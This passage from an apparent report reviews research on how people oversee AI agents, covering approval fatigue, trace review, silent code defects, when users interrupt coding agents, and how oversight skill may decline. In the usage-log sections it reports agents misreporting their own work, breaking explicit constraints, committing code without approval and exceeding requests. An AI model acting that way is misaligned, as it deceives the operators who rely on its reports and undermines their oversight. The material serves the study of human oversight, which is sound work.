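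The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had different tasks or employers, or more experience. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 10 sessions in every 10,000 cause serious harm in both modes, but that the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Nothing suggests that flagging was so uneven, but the published figures can't rule it out. They are best read as a sign that removing most prompts did not cause an obvious rise in harm.

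### Reading the record of an agent's work

Most errors are harder to recognise than a dangerous command. An agent that has spent ten minutes on the web leaves a trace, which is a record of its steps with descriptions and screenshots. The operator has to decide from this trace whether to trust the agent's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people make this decision. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

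Participants in the opening study ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 went wrong on adding a pizza to a shopping cart, 5 of 10 on listing a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 on calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

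Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text justified the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They tested each design on different tasks, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

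Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, as a flowchart of sensible steps usually does. In the database migration, the step "copy the credit column to the credit limit column" would look just as reasonable to an operator who didn't know that the amounts were debts.

For the last study the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked to the relevant part of the trace. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's account, so a false claim in the trace still got a green tick. Twelve new participants judged answers produced with GPT-5, half with the new interface and half with Magentic-UI's standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

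| Result | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people recognise more errors. It may have saved them some time, and it seems to have made them more confident when they accepted an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this extra confidence. These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% intervals for accuracy and time include no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

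Recognising 13 of 24 errors is far better than refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands, but these participants knew their job was to judge each answer. They had about five minutes per answer and could redo the task in a browser. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Checks that miss the error

People may also check an agent's work without learning anything about the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the supplied tests, and sometimes passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

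Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
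| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the top two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

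The same applies to the misread "credit" column. If the operator asks the agent to confirm that all 4,000 records arrived, it can truthfully say yes. The operator would find the mistake in a minute by looking up one customer known to have overpaid, but has to think of doing so.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so 39% is not a general detection rate. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

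A visible failure may briefly make reviewers more attentive. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after one where the code had failed its tests, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### When people step in during a task

An operator who watches the agent can stop it before an error spreads. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which people could stop the agent at any step. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks with a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action before carrying it out. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent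 ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the shared tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. The paper's total of 1,476 human steps doesn't match these averages, which imply about 500.

Participants described three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- *Errors*: the agent chose a location filter before it had finished the product search, or repeated a useless action.
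- *Preferences*: the agent ignored a price limit, or the user had not thought to name a brand of toothpaste until the agent was about to pick one.
- *Difficult pages*: the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a test for robots, or the user took over early to prevent a mistake that might be impossible to undo.

In the toothpaste case, asking the user at the start might not have helped, because they realized they had a preference only when they saw the agent's choice.

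Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four patterns by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did and whether they gave control back:

- *Hands-off* users let the agent run and did not step in.
- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often, usually late, and took turns with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users made short corrections earlier on and nearly always gave control back.

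The researchers set the sorting method to produce four groups, and 20 people are too few to establish that there are four types of user. But the range still matters for design, because a product that relies on users to interrupt the agent gives hands-off users very little protection.

If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could ask at those moments and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction and tested them on 251 steps, 37 of which were interventions. Their best model flagged 16 steps, correctly identifying 8 interventions and missing 29. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a program that never predicted an intervention would score. The paper's main reported gain in accuracy, 61 to 63 percentage points, is over untrained versions of the same models, which were right on less than a quarter of steps. Still, the trained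 model was more selective than Claude 4 Sonnet, which flagged about 67 steps to catch 12 interventions.

Sixteen people then tried an agent that asked for their input when the model predicted they would intervene. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. However, twelve of them had never used the original, and the questionnaire measured satisfaction rather than errors caught.

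A model trained on users' behaviour learns when people step in, which may not be when they should. If users overlook estimated prices, the model will learn not to flag them.

### Out of practice

The experiments so far measure attention over a few minutes or hours. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives a reason to expect reviewers to get worse over much longer periods. The more of a job an automated system handles, the less practice its operator gets. When the system fails, perhaps in a rare and difficult case, the operator who has to take over is out of practice and may not have followed what the system was doing.

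A bookkeeper who enters every invoice by hand soon learns which customers tend to overpay. If an agent enters them all for a year, the bookkeeper may forget what a normal balance looks like and a new colleague will never have learned, but both would have to notice that the "credit" column is wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An operator has to follow the agent's plan, tool calls and output, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, while doing their own work. People therefore take shortcuts, such as judging an explanation by how fluent it sounds. They also get less practice in the underlying work, so they recognise fewer errors when they do look. If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, hasty approvals could make the agents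 worse by rewarding them for summaries that are easy to approve.

There is good evidence that people take these shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of research on automation, as well as an interview study, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Some of the 17 developers interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and judged the code by the quality of the plan. The participants who trusted a reasonable-looking process in Magentic-UI made a similar mistake.

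The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent, and brain connectivity during one task is weak evidence about lasting ability. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as "potential".

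*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. This shows that people learn less about code they didn't write, which makes it harder to take over, but not that they became worse programmers.

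If reviewers' skills did decline, they would probably catch fewer errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But the experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

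Fatigue and lost skill also need different remedies. Breaks and fewer prompts may restore attention within a day, but a bookkeeper who no longer knows the accounts needs to do some of the bookkeeping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for this reason. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and that companies choose approvers who don't stand to gain from the work.

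### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn to supervise agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that following an agent's long series of actions as they happen is much harder than judging a page returned by a search engine, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence for the objection. They showed participants the results of their first three tasks, then gave them three more. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often, but they recognised more defects when they checked. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the study's interface, and one participant reported looking for "a trap" after seeing the results. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed.

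Ordinary work seldom provides such feedback. An operator who approves a wrong credit limit may hear about it months later or not at all. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A company could also use the results to give reviewers feedback and estimate r. But the method is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors rather than the real ones.

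Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools, such as clearer traces and explanations, are necessary but doubt that they are enough to solve the problem. The trace-review experiment supports this doubt, since its new interface raised people's confidence without helping them recognise more errors.

### Fewer stops in better places

Designers could also relieve the overseer by having agents stop less often, and only where a person's judgement matters. Mitchell and colleagues include this among their remedies. One reason for it is approval fatigue. If attention falls from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulate, an operator who sees only a few prompts should stay closer to 17%.

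But a 17% catch rate still means missing five dangerous commands in six. Showing fewer prompts also helps only if enough of the dangerous commands are still shown. Suppose an operator who sees every prompt catches 5% of dangerous commands, and one who sees a small selection catches 17% of those in it. The selection then has to include at least 29% of the dangerous commands to be an improvement. A good filter could easily manage that, but a random selection would have to keep nearly a third of all prompts.

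Plan approval is the most obvious candidate for a better point at which to stop an agent for review, given how often Claude Code users reject plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success in stopping such actions as much once they were visible. Approving a plan seems to prevent some errors without making people much better at catching the rest. It could even make them worse if they treat the plan as a record of what the agent did, as some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did.

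*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, suggests that people focus on the finished code rather than on the actions they approve along the way. It found that 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other users, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can send a password to an outside server without leaving any trace in the code.

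Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make respondents review actions more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier use explained little of the difference. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. This suggests that people don't automatically read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, although the survey didn't record how many prompts each person saw.

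People who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. They may be more careful in general. People may also pay more attention to an approval prompt when it shows something concrete to check, such as the names of the tables an agent is asking to delete.

Users say they want agents to check in at certain points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. In a smaller survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. These are preferences, and all of Wu and colleagues' figures are self-reported.

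None of these studies randomly assigned people to see many stops or few while keeping the planted errors the same. Such an experiment could separate the effect of fewer stops from the effect of better-chosen ones. It would need to run for weeks in people's own projects, because a single session can't show whether attention lasts or skill fades.

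## Logs of coding agents: when people step in and why

Usage logs record how people work with agents on their own projects, where no researcher has planted an error or told them to look for one. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a question, an interruption or a complaint, and three large studies of coding agents used different definitions.

### Three sets of logs

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy compares questions and interruptions across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude sorted the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

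*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of sessions with coding agents, from developers who agreed to make them public. The developers use Entire.io, a tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. (A different group wrote *Proactive Service Agents*.) Most of their 20,574 sessions come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat, so this study shares some of its data with the SWE-chat study.

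| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 | September 2024 to April 2026 |
| People | Claude Code users in general | 589 developers with public projects | Developers from 1,639 public projects |
| Agents | Claude Code | Eight main agents, with 69% of sessions from Claude Code | Mainly Cursor and Claude Code, where the log names the agent |
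| What they counted | Questions and interruptions | Questions, interruptions and pushback | Episodes with visible pushback |
| Who applied the labels | Claude | Qwen 3.5 9B, for pushback | GPT-5.4 |
| Human check | Comparison with internal data where possible | Model matched people on 79 of 100 messages (pushback or not) | People confirmed 93% of 200 sampled episodes |

A few people can sway the SWE-chat results. The dataset's 589 developers contributed about 30 sessions each on average, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own code project. By contrast, a later study by Anthropic used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Neither public dataset covers companies' private code.

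All three studies are mostly or entirely about software work, which Anthropic notes is unusually easy to supervise. A lawyer who must redo the research to check an agent's memo may supervise quite differently.

### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

For the reasons behind each stop, Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, then group similar reasons together.

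| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
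| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The lists cover 92% of Claude's stops but only 68% of interruptions, so nearly a third of interruptions had some other reason.

Claude mostly stops to ask for decisions or context. Choices and approvals make up 46% of stops, and test results, clarifications and credentials make up another 46%. When people interrupt Claude, the largest published category of reasons combines corrections with missing context. For example, a developer who types "that server runs an older version" may be correcting a careless mistake or supplying a fact the agent had no way to find.

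At least 31% of interruptions had little to do with a mistake in the work. The person was tired of waiting, already had enough help or wanted to do the next part. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents make errors, and it also leaves out any errors people miss.

In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interruptions came right after the agent presented a finished plan, although presenting plans accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. The published totals imply, very roughly, that people interrupted between a third and a half of all plans. That is close to the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject, so some of these interruptions are probably people rejecting a plan when prompted to approve it.

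### What changes with experience

Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, where Claude acts without permission prompts. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the interruptions suggest that people who turn off the prompts keep watching. But they don't show that these users catch as many problems as before. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise simply because the prompts are gone.

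The experienced users may also be different kinds of people from the newcomers and do different work. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each action.

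The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns left little time to interrupt. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. An unwatched error has time to spread in turns this long.

Data from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, suggest that people supervise harder work less closely. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

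Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so the two figures don't describe the same set of sessions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded. Still, the two trends together are better evidence of a more capable agent than the drop in interventions alone.

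### Does Claude ask more often than people interrupt?

Anthropic found that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that the difference grows as tasks get harder. On the most complex goals, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic.

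Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions less often than users interrupted it. It asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The project's website, SWE-chat's *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), gives an overall figure of 3.4% for questions. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their figure was so far below Anthropic's.

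The studies report fairly similar interruption rates and differ mainly on questions, most likely because they count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only uses of Claude Code's question tool, which offers suggested answers. Their example of a clarification is a use of this tool, and the totals also fit, since the logs contain 8,601 calls to it and 229,000 user messages, a ratio of 3.8%. Anthropic had Claude look for stops in completed turns, which can include a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

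Suppose the agent in the database migration finishes its first pass and asks, "Two accounts share a phone number. Do they belong together?" Under Anthropic's approach this would probably count as a stop to ask, but in a count of tool calls it would be a normal end to a turn.

By a rough calculation, a count of tool calls could miss about half of Claude's stops. A tool with suggested answers suits offering choices and clarifying requests, which together make up 48% of the stops in Anthropic's table. If Claude used the tool for those and typed everything else, its 16.4% rate on the most complex goals would appear as 7.9% in a count of tool calls. Claude asked less than half as often on the simplest tasks, so the count there would be below 4%. An average of 3.4% over all kinds of work is near the low end of what this would predict.

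In the SWE-chat data too, how often agents asked questions varied with the kind of work. They asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or restructured, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Explaining existing code is the most common specific request in these logs, which lowers the average.

Differences between the users could lower it further. In 39% of the SWE-chat sessions, a model classified the user as an "expert nitpicker", who gives precise instructions and corrections. Such users may leave the agent less to ask about. The logs also omit sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely, and some of those may have ended with an unanswered question.

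Anthropic's classifier could instead overcount requests for clarification by including polite closing offers, such as "Would you like me to add tests as well?" Anthropic says it checked its classifications against internal data where possible, but outsiders can't reproduce the count.

Newer models are an unlikely explanation, because Baumann and colleagues describe the rates as fairly stable from January to September. Yet an earlier version of their paper gave 1.4%, less than half the present figure. The dataset has more than tripled since its first release, and the added developers' agents may ask more questions. Because the figure has changed so much with the sample, it should be read with a wide margin of error.

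Developers who adopt a new logging tool early are probably experienced with agents, so based on Anthropic's curve they should interrupt in roughly 9% of turns. They interrupt in about 4.5%, and neither study explains the difference.

Applying both definitions to the same sessions would settle most of the dispute, but nobody seems to have done it. The SWE-chat transcripts are public, so a researcher could add the questions in Claude's ordinary replies to the count. If the total rose from 3% to around 10%, Anthropic's finding would hold for these developers too. If it stayed near 3%, the difference would have to come from the users, the tasks or Anthropic's classifier. Until then, the claim that coding agents rarely ask for clarification holds only for questions asked through the tool.

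As in the benchmarks, frequent questions aren't necessarily useful, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) studies one long project to make low-level code run faster, in which Claude Code asked the person in charge 35 structured questions. Of these, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop, and many of those 24 were probably attempts to finish rather than signs of doubt.

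### How much of pushback is an error

Baumann and colleagues classified 45.7% of user messages to Claude Code as pushback, and adding interruptions brings the total to 50.2%. Pushback includes more than responses to errors, so these figures don't measure how often the agent went wrong. Their instructions to the classifier count a change of direction as a correction, and give "actually, let's do X instead" as one example. A developer who sees a working page and decides to drop a button counts as pushing back, even though the agent did what it was told.

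The classifier also misses some corrections. Its instructions give "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that isn't pushback, but experienced programmers often use such questions to push back. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, 12 of the 19 corrections were phrased as questions.

With 79% accuracy, overcounts and undercounts may largely cancel out. If all the errors were in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

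Using a stricter definition, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. More than two-thirds of those sessions come from the first release of SWE-chat, for which Baumann and colleagues had reported pushback in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues combined several messages about one problem into a single episode. They also required quoted evidence, and a second check by the model discarded 46% of the episodes it had first extracted. Intervention rates for two products are therefore hard to compare unless the same people counted both in the same way.

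### What developers object to

After these checks, Tang and colleagues had 16,118 episodes. The table shows what went wrong, with examples from their records. An episode can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All | Code editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Turned a one-column database change into a full migration |
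| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Confirmed that all ten tasks were done, just before the feature failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
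| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Joined commands in a way the system didn't accept |

Their account of causes is less reliable, because the model's labels matched the human ones only 72% of the time:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
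| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.9% |
| Vague or incomplete instruction | 15.4% |
| Acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| Expanded the scope | 9.5% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.3% |
| Let a default habit override an explicit preference | 2.4% |

These causes limit how much clarifying questions could help. A question helps most when the instruction was vague, which was the case in about 15% of the episodes. Even if every undetermined case also involved a vague instruction, the share would reach only about 42%. In the largest group, the developer had already supplied the necessary information, so the agent had nothing to ask. When an agent commits code without approval after being told not to, a harness that blocks the commit would help more than making the agent better at noticing gaps in its instructions.

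The shares cover only the errors people complain about, not everything agents get wrong. A developer who has just written a rule will notice when the agent breaks it and will probably object in the chat, but may fix a small coding error by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues point out that their data don't include such repairs, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

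Most episodes wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust but did not damage the project. About 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse.

### Fewer complaints, different complaints

The rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages over that period, or 0.000264 episodes per message per day.

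The rate may have fallen partly because more of the later sessions come from the command line, where episodes are less frequent (5 per 100 messages, compared with 13 in code editors). But even a complete switch from code editors to the command line would lower the rate by only about 8 per 100 messages, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The rest could come from better models or from developers learning to write clearer instructions.

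Broken constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the share of wrong diagnoses, faulty code and overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes its tests, whereas it is harder to measure whether a model follows a developer's particular rules and reports honestly. The logs are consistent with this explanation but contain no information about how the models were trained.

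The evidence of growth is stronger for broken constraints than for false reports. Broken constraints gained share both in code editors and on the command line. False reports clearly gained share only when the researchers pooled all sessions. Within each setting, the rise was too small to rule out chance, so the pooled trend may partly reflect the growth of command-line sessions, where false reports are more common.

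The share of episodes with a broken constraint can also rise while the number of such episodes falls. For example, if episodes fall from 15 to 8 per 100 messages and the share with a broken constraint rises from 30% to 45%, the number with a broken constraint falls from 4.5 to 3.6 per 100 messages.

False reports still deserve more attention than their share alone suggests, because the operator uses the agent's reports to decide what to check. If the migration agent reports that it has compared all 4,000 records with the old database when it hasn't, the operator has less reason to check any of them.

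### Why people seem to do nearly all the fixing

Tang and colleagues report that 91.5% of visible fixes came after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in 3.0% of cases, and developers took over in the other 5.5%. The study's definition of an episode largely produces this result, so it isn't strong evidence that agents can't repair their own mistakes. An error entered the dataset only if a developer objected to it, which left out any bug that an agent found by running its tests and fixed before replying.

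Suppose agents make 1,000 errors. They fix 600 before anyone comments, developers object to 300, and nobody notices the last 100. If the agents then fix 270 of the 300, they have made 600 of their 870 repairs unprompted. A study of only the errors developers objected to would leave out those 600, so people would appear to have prompted nearly every repair.

The percentage is also based on only the 1,504 episodes (9.3%) that show a fix within the conversation. Developers tend to report failures but move on without comment when something works, so it is unknown whether anyone fixed the problem in the remaining episodes.

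Episodes with malformed commands show some of the self-correction that the definition otherwise obscures. These commands usually produce an error message at once, and the model labelled about 20% of the episodes as self-corrected. Agents seem to fix more errors on their own when they get immediate feedback.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers correcting agents as they work. This may well be true, especially for constraints agents had already ignored once. To establish it, a study would have to sample errors whether or not anyone complained about them, then record who found each one.

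### What a low intervention rate can mean

An operator who rarely steps in may have a competent agent. The same figure can come from an operator who isn't paying attention, or from tasks so easy that few things go wrong. In the simplest case, the number of interventions is the number of errors multiplied by the share the operator catches. Three teams with invented numbers can then look identical:

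| Team | Turns with an error, per 100 | Share caught | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, hard tasks, attentive operator | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Weak agent, hard tasks, inattentive operator | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Weak agent, easy tasks, attentive operator | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |

A manager who sees only the fourth column would treat all three teams alike. But giving the second team's agent more autonomy would be reckless, and the third team will have problems as soon as its tasks get harder.

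The same difficulty appears in real data from code editors and the command line. Developers objected less than half as often per message on the command line as in code editors. Agents may have done better there, or people who delegate larger jobs may read less of the result. When agents did cause damage, it reached beyond the code to the wider project or outside systems, such as a live website, in 39% of cases on the command line and 14% in code editors.

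In the SWE-chat data, pushback seems to depend heavily on how visible an error is. Work on user interfaces, where errors such as a misplaced button are easy to see, had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. Sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code drew about as much pushback as other sessions, even though an automatic scanner found that this code introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves. If people had been catching these weaknesses, they would probably have pushed back more in those sessions.

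Task difficulty and users' attention are both changing, which makes trends in the intervention rate harder to interpret. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people use OpenAI's Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users now run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Harder tasks should raise the intervention rate and divided attention should lower it, so the rate could stay flat even if both change a lot.

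Stepping in can also help when the agent has made no error. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, every large gain in speed followed a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or rejected its claim to have reached a limit, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. A less demanding person would have intervened less and ended up with slower code, which a count of errors would not show.

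### Measures that would separate the explanations

Three further measures would distinguish between the possible reasons for a fall in interventions.

| Measure | Agent has improved | Operator pays less attention | Tasks are easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a fixed set of tasks | Rises | No change | No change |
| Share of planted errors the operator catches | No change | Falls | No change |
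| Errors in a random sample of turns where nobody stepped in | Fewer | More | Fewer |

A fixed set of tasks need not be an artificial benchmark. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded sessions with new agents. A model extracts from each recording what the user wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and what prompted each request. A simulated user then responds to the new agent on that basis. The score accounts for both the result and the effort:

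score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where s is the share of goals met, n_real is the number of follow-up messages the real user sent, and n_sim is the number the simulated user needed. If the real user sent 9 follow-ups, an agent that meets 80% of the goals after 4 scores 0.8 × 10/5 = 1.6. One that meets 90% after 14 scores 0.9 × 10/15 = 0.6. The first agent completed less of the work, so success should also appear as a separate figure.

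To test the method, Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that had annoyed the original user and a second agent to avoid them. The second agent scored higher on 52 of 89 tasks and lower on 23, so the score detects the difference but is noisy for any single session. The score can also miss errors that the original user missed. If the person who ran the migration never noticed the wrong credit limits, the simulated user is unlikely to object to them.

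Planted errors measure reviewers' attention directly, which is why Mitchell and colleagues proposed them. Auditing turns where nobody stepped in has the advantage of using real mistakes. Suppose an operator steps in during 50 of 1,000 turns and corrects a real error in 40 of them. An independent reviewer then checks a random 100 of the other 950 turns and finds 4 errors. At that rate, the operator would have missed about 38 errors and caught 40 of 78, or 51%. Because the reviewer found only 4 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 73%, so the company would need to check several hundred turns to detect a modest decline.

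Later outcomes, such as bug reports and reversed changes, are easier to collect, but those that people control may reflect either the quality of the agent's work or how closely people checked it. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 56% when they shared the writing. The researchers note that the agent may have produced better code in the first case, or the developers may have looked less closely. A fault that appears in use is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the operator noticed anything at the time.

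## What operators' experience and social knowledge add

Usage logs record what an operator told an agent, but rarely how the operator knew it. Suppose the bookkeeper in the database migration tells the agent to leave the largest customer's account until last. Two years ago, an update sent that customer a wrong invoice, and since then the staff have always phoned the customer before changing anything on the account. The old database contains the invoice and its correction but no record of the phone calls.

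The staff know, for example, that the finance manager officially approves refunds but the owner expects to hear about any large one first. They also know that a customer in the middle of a dispute may take a routine balance letter as a threat. If the owner tells them to finish by Friday and also to check every record by hand, they can usually tell which instruction the owner will relax if they can't do both.

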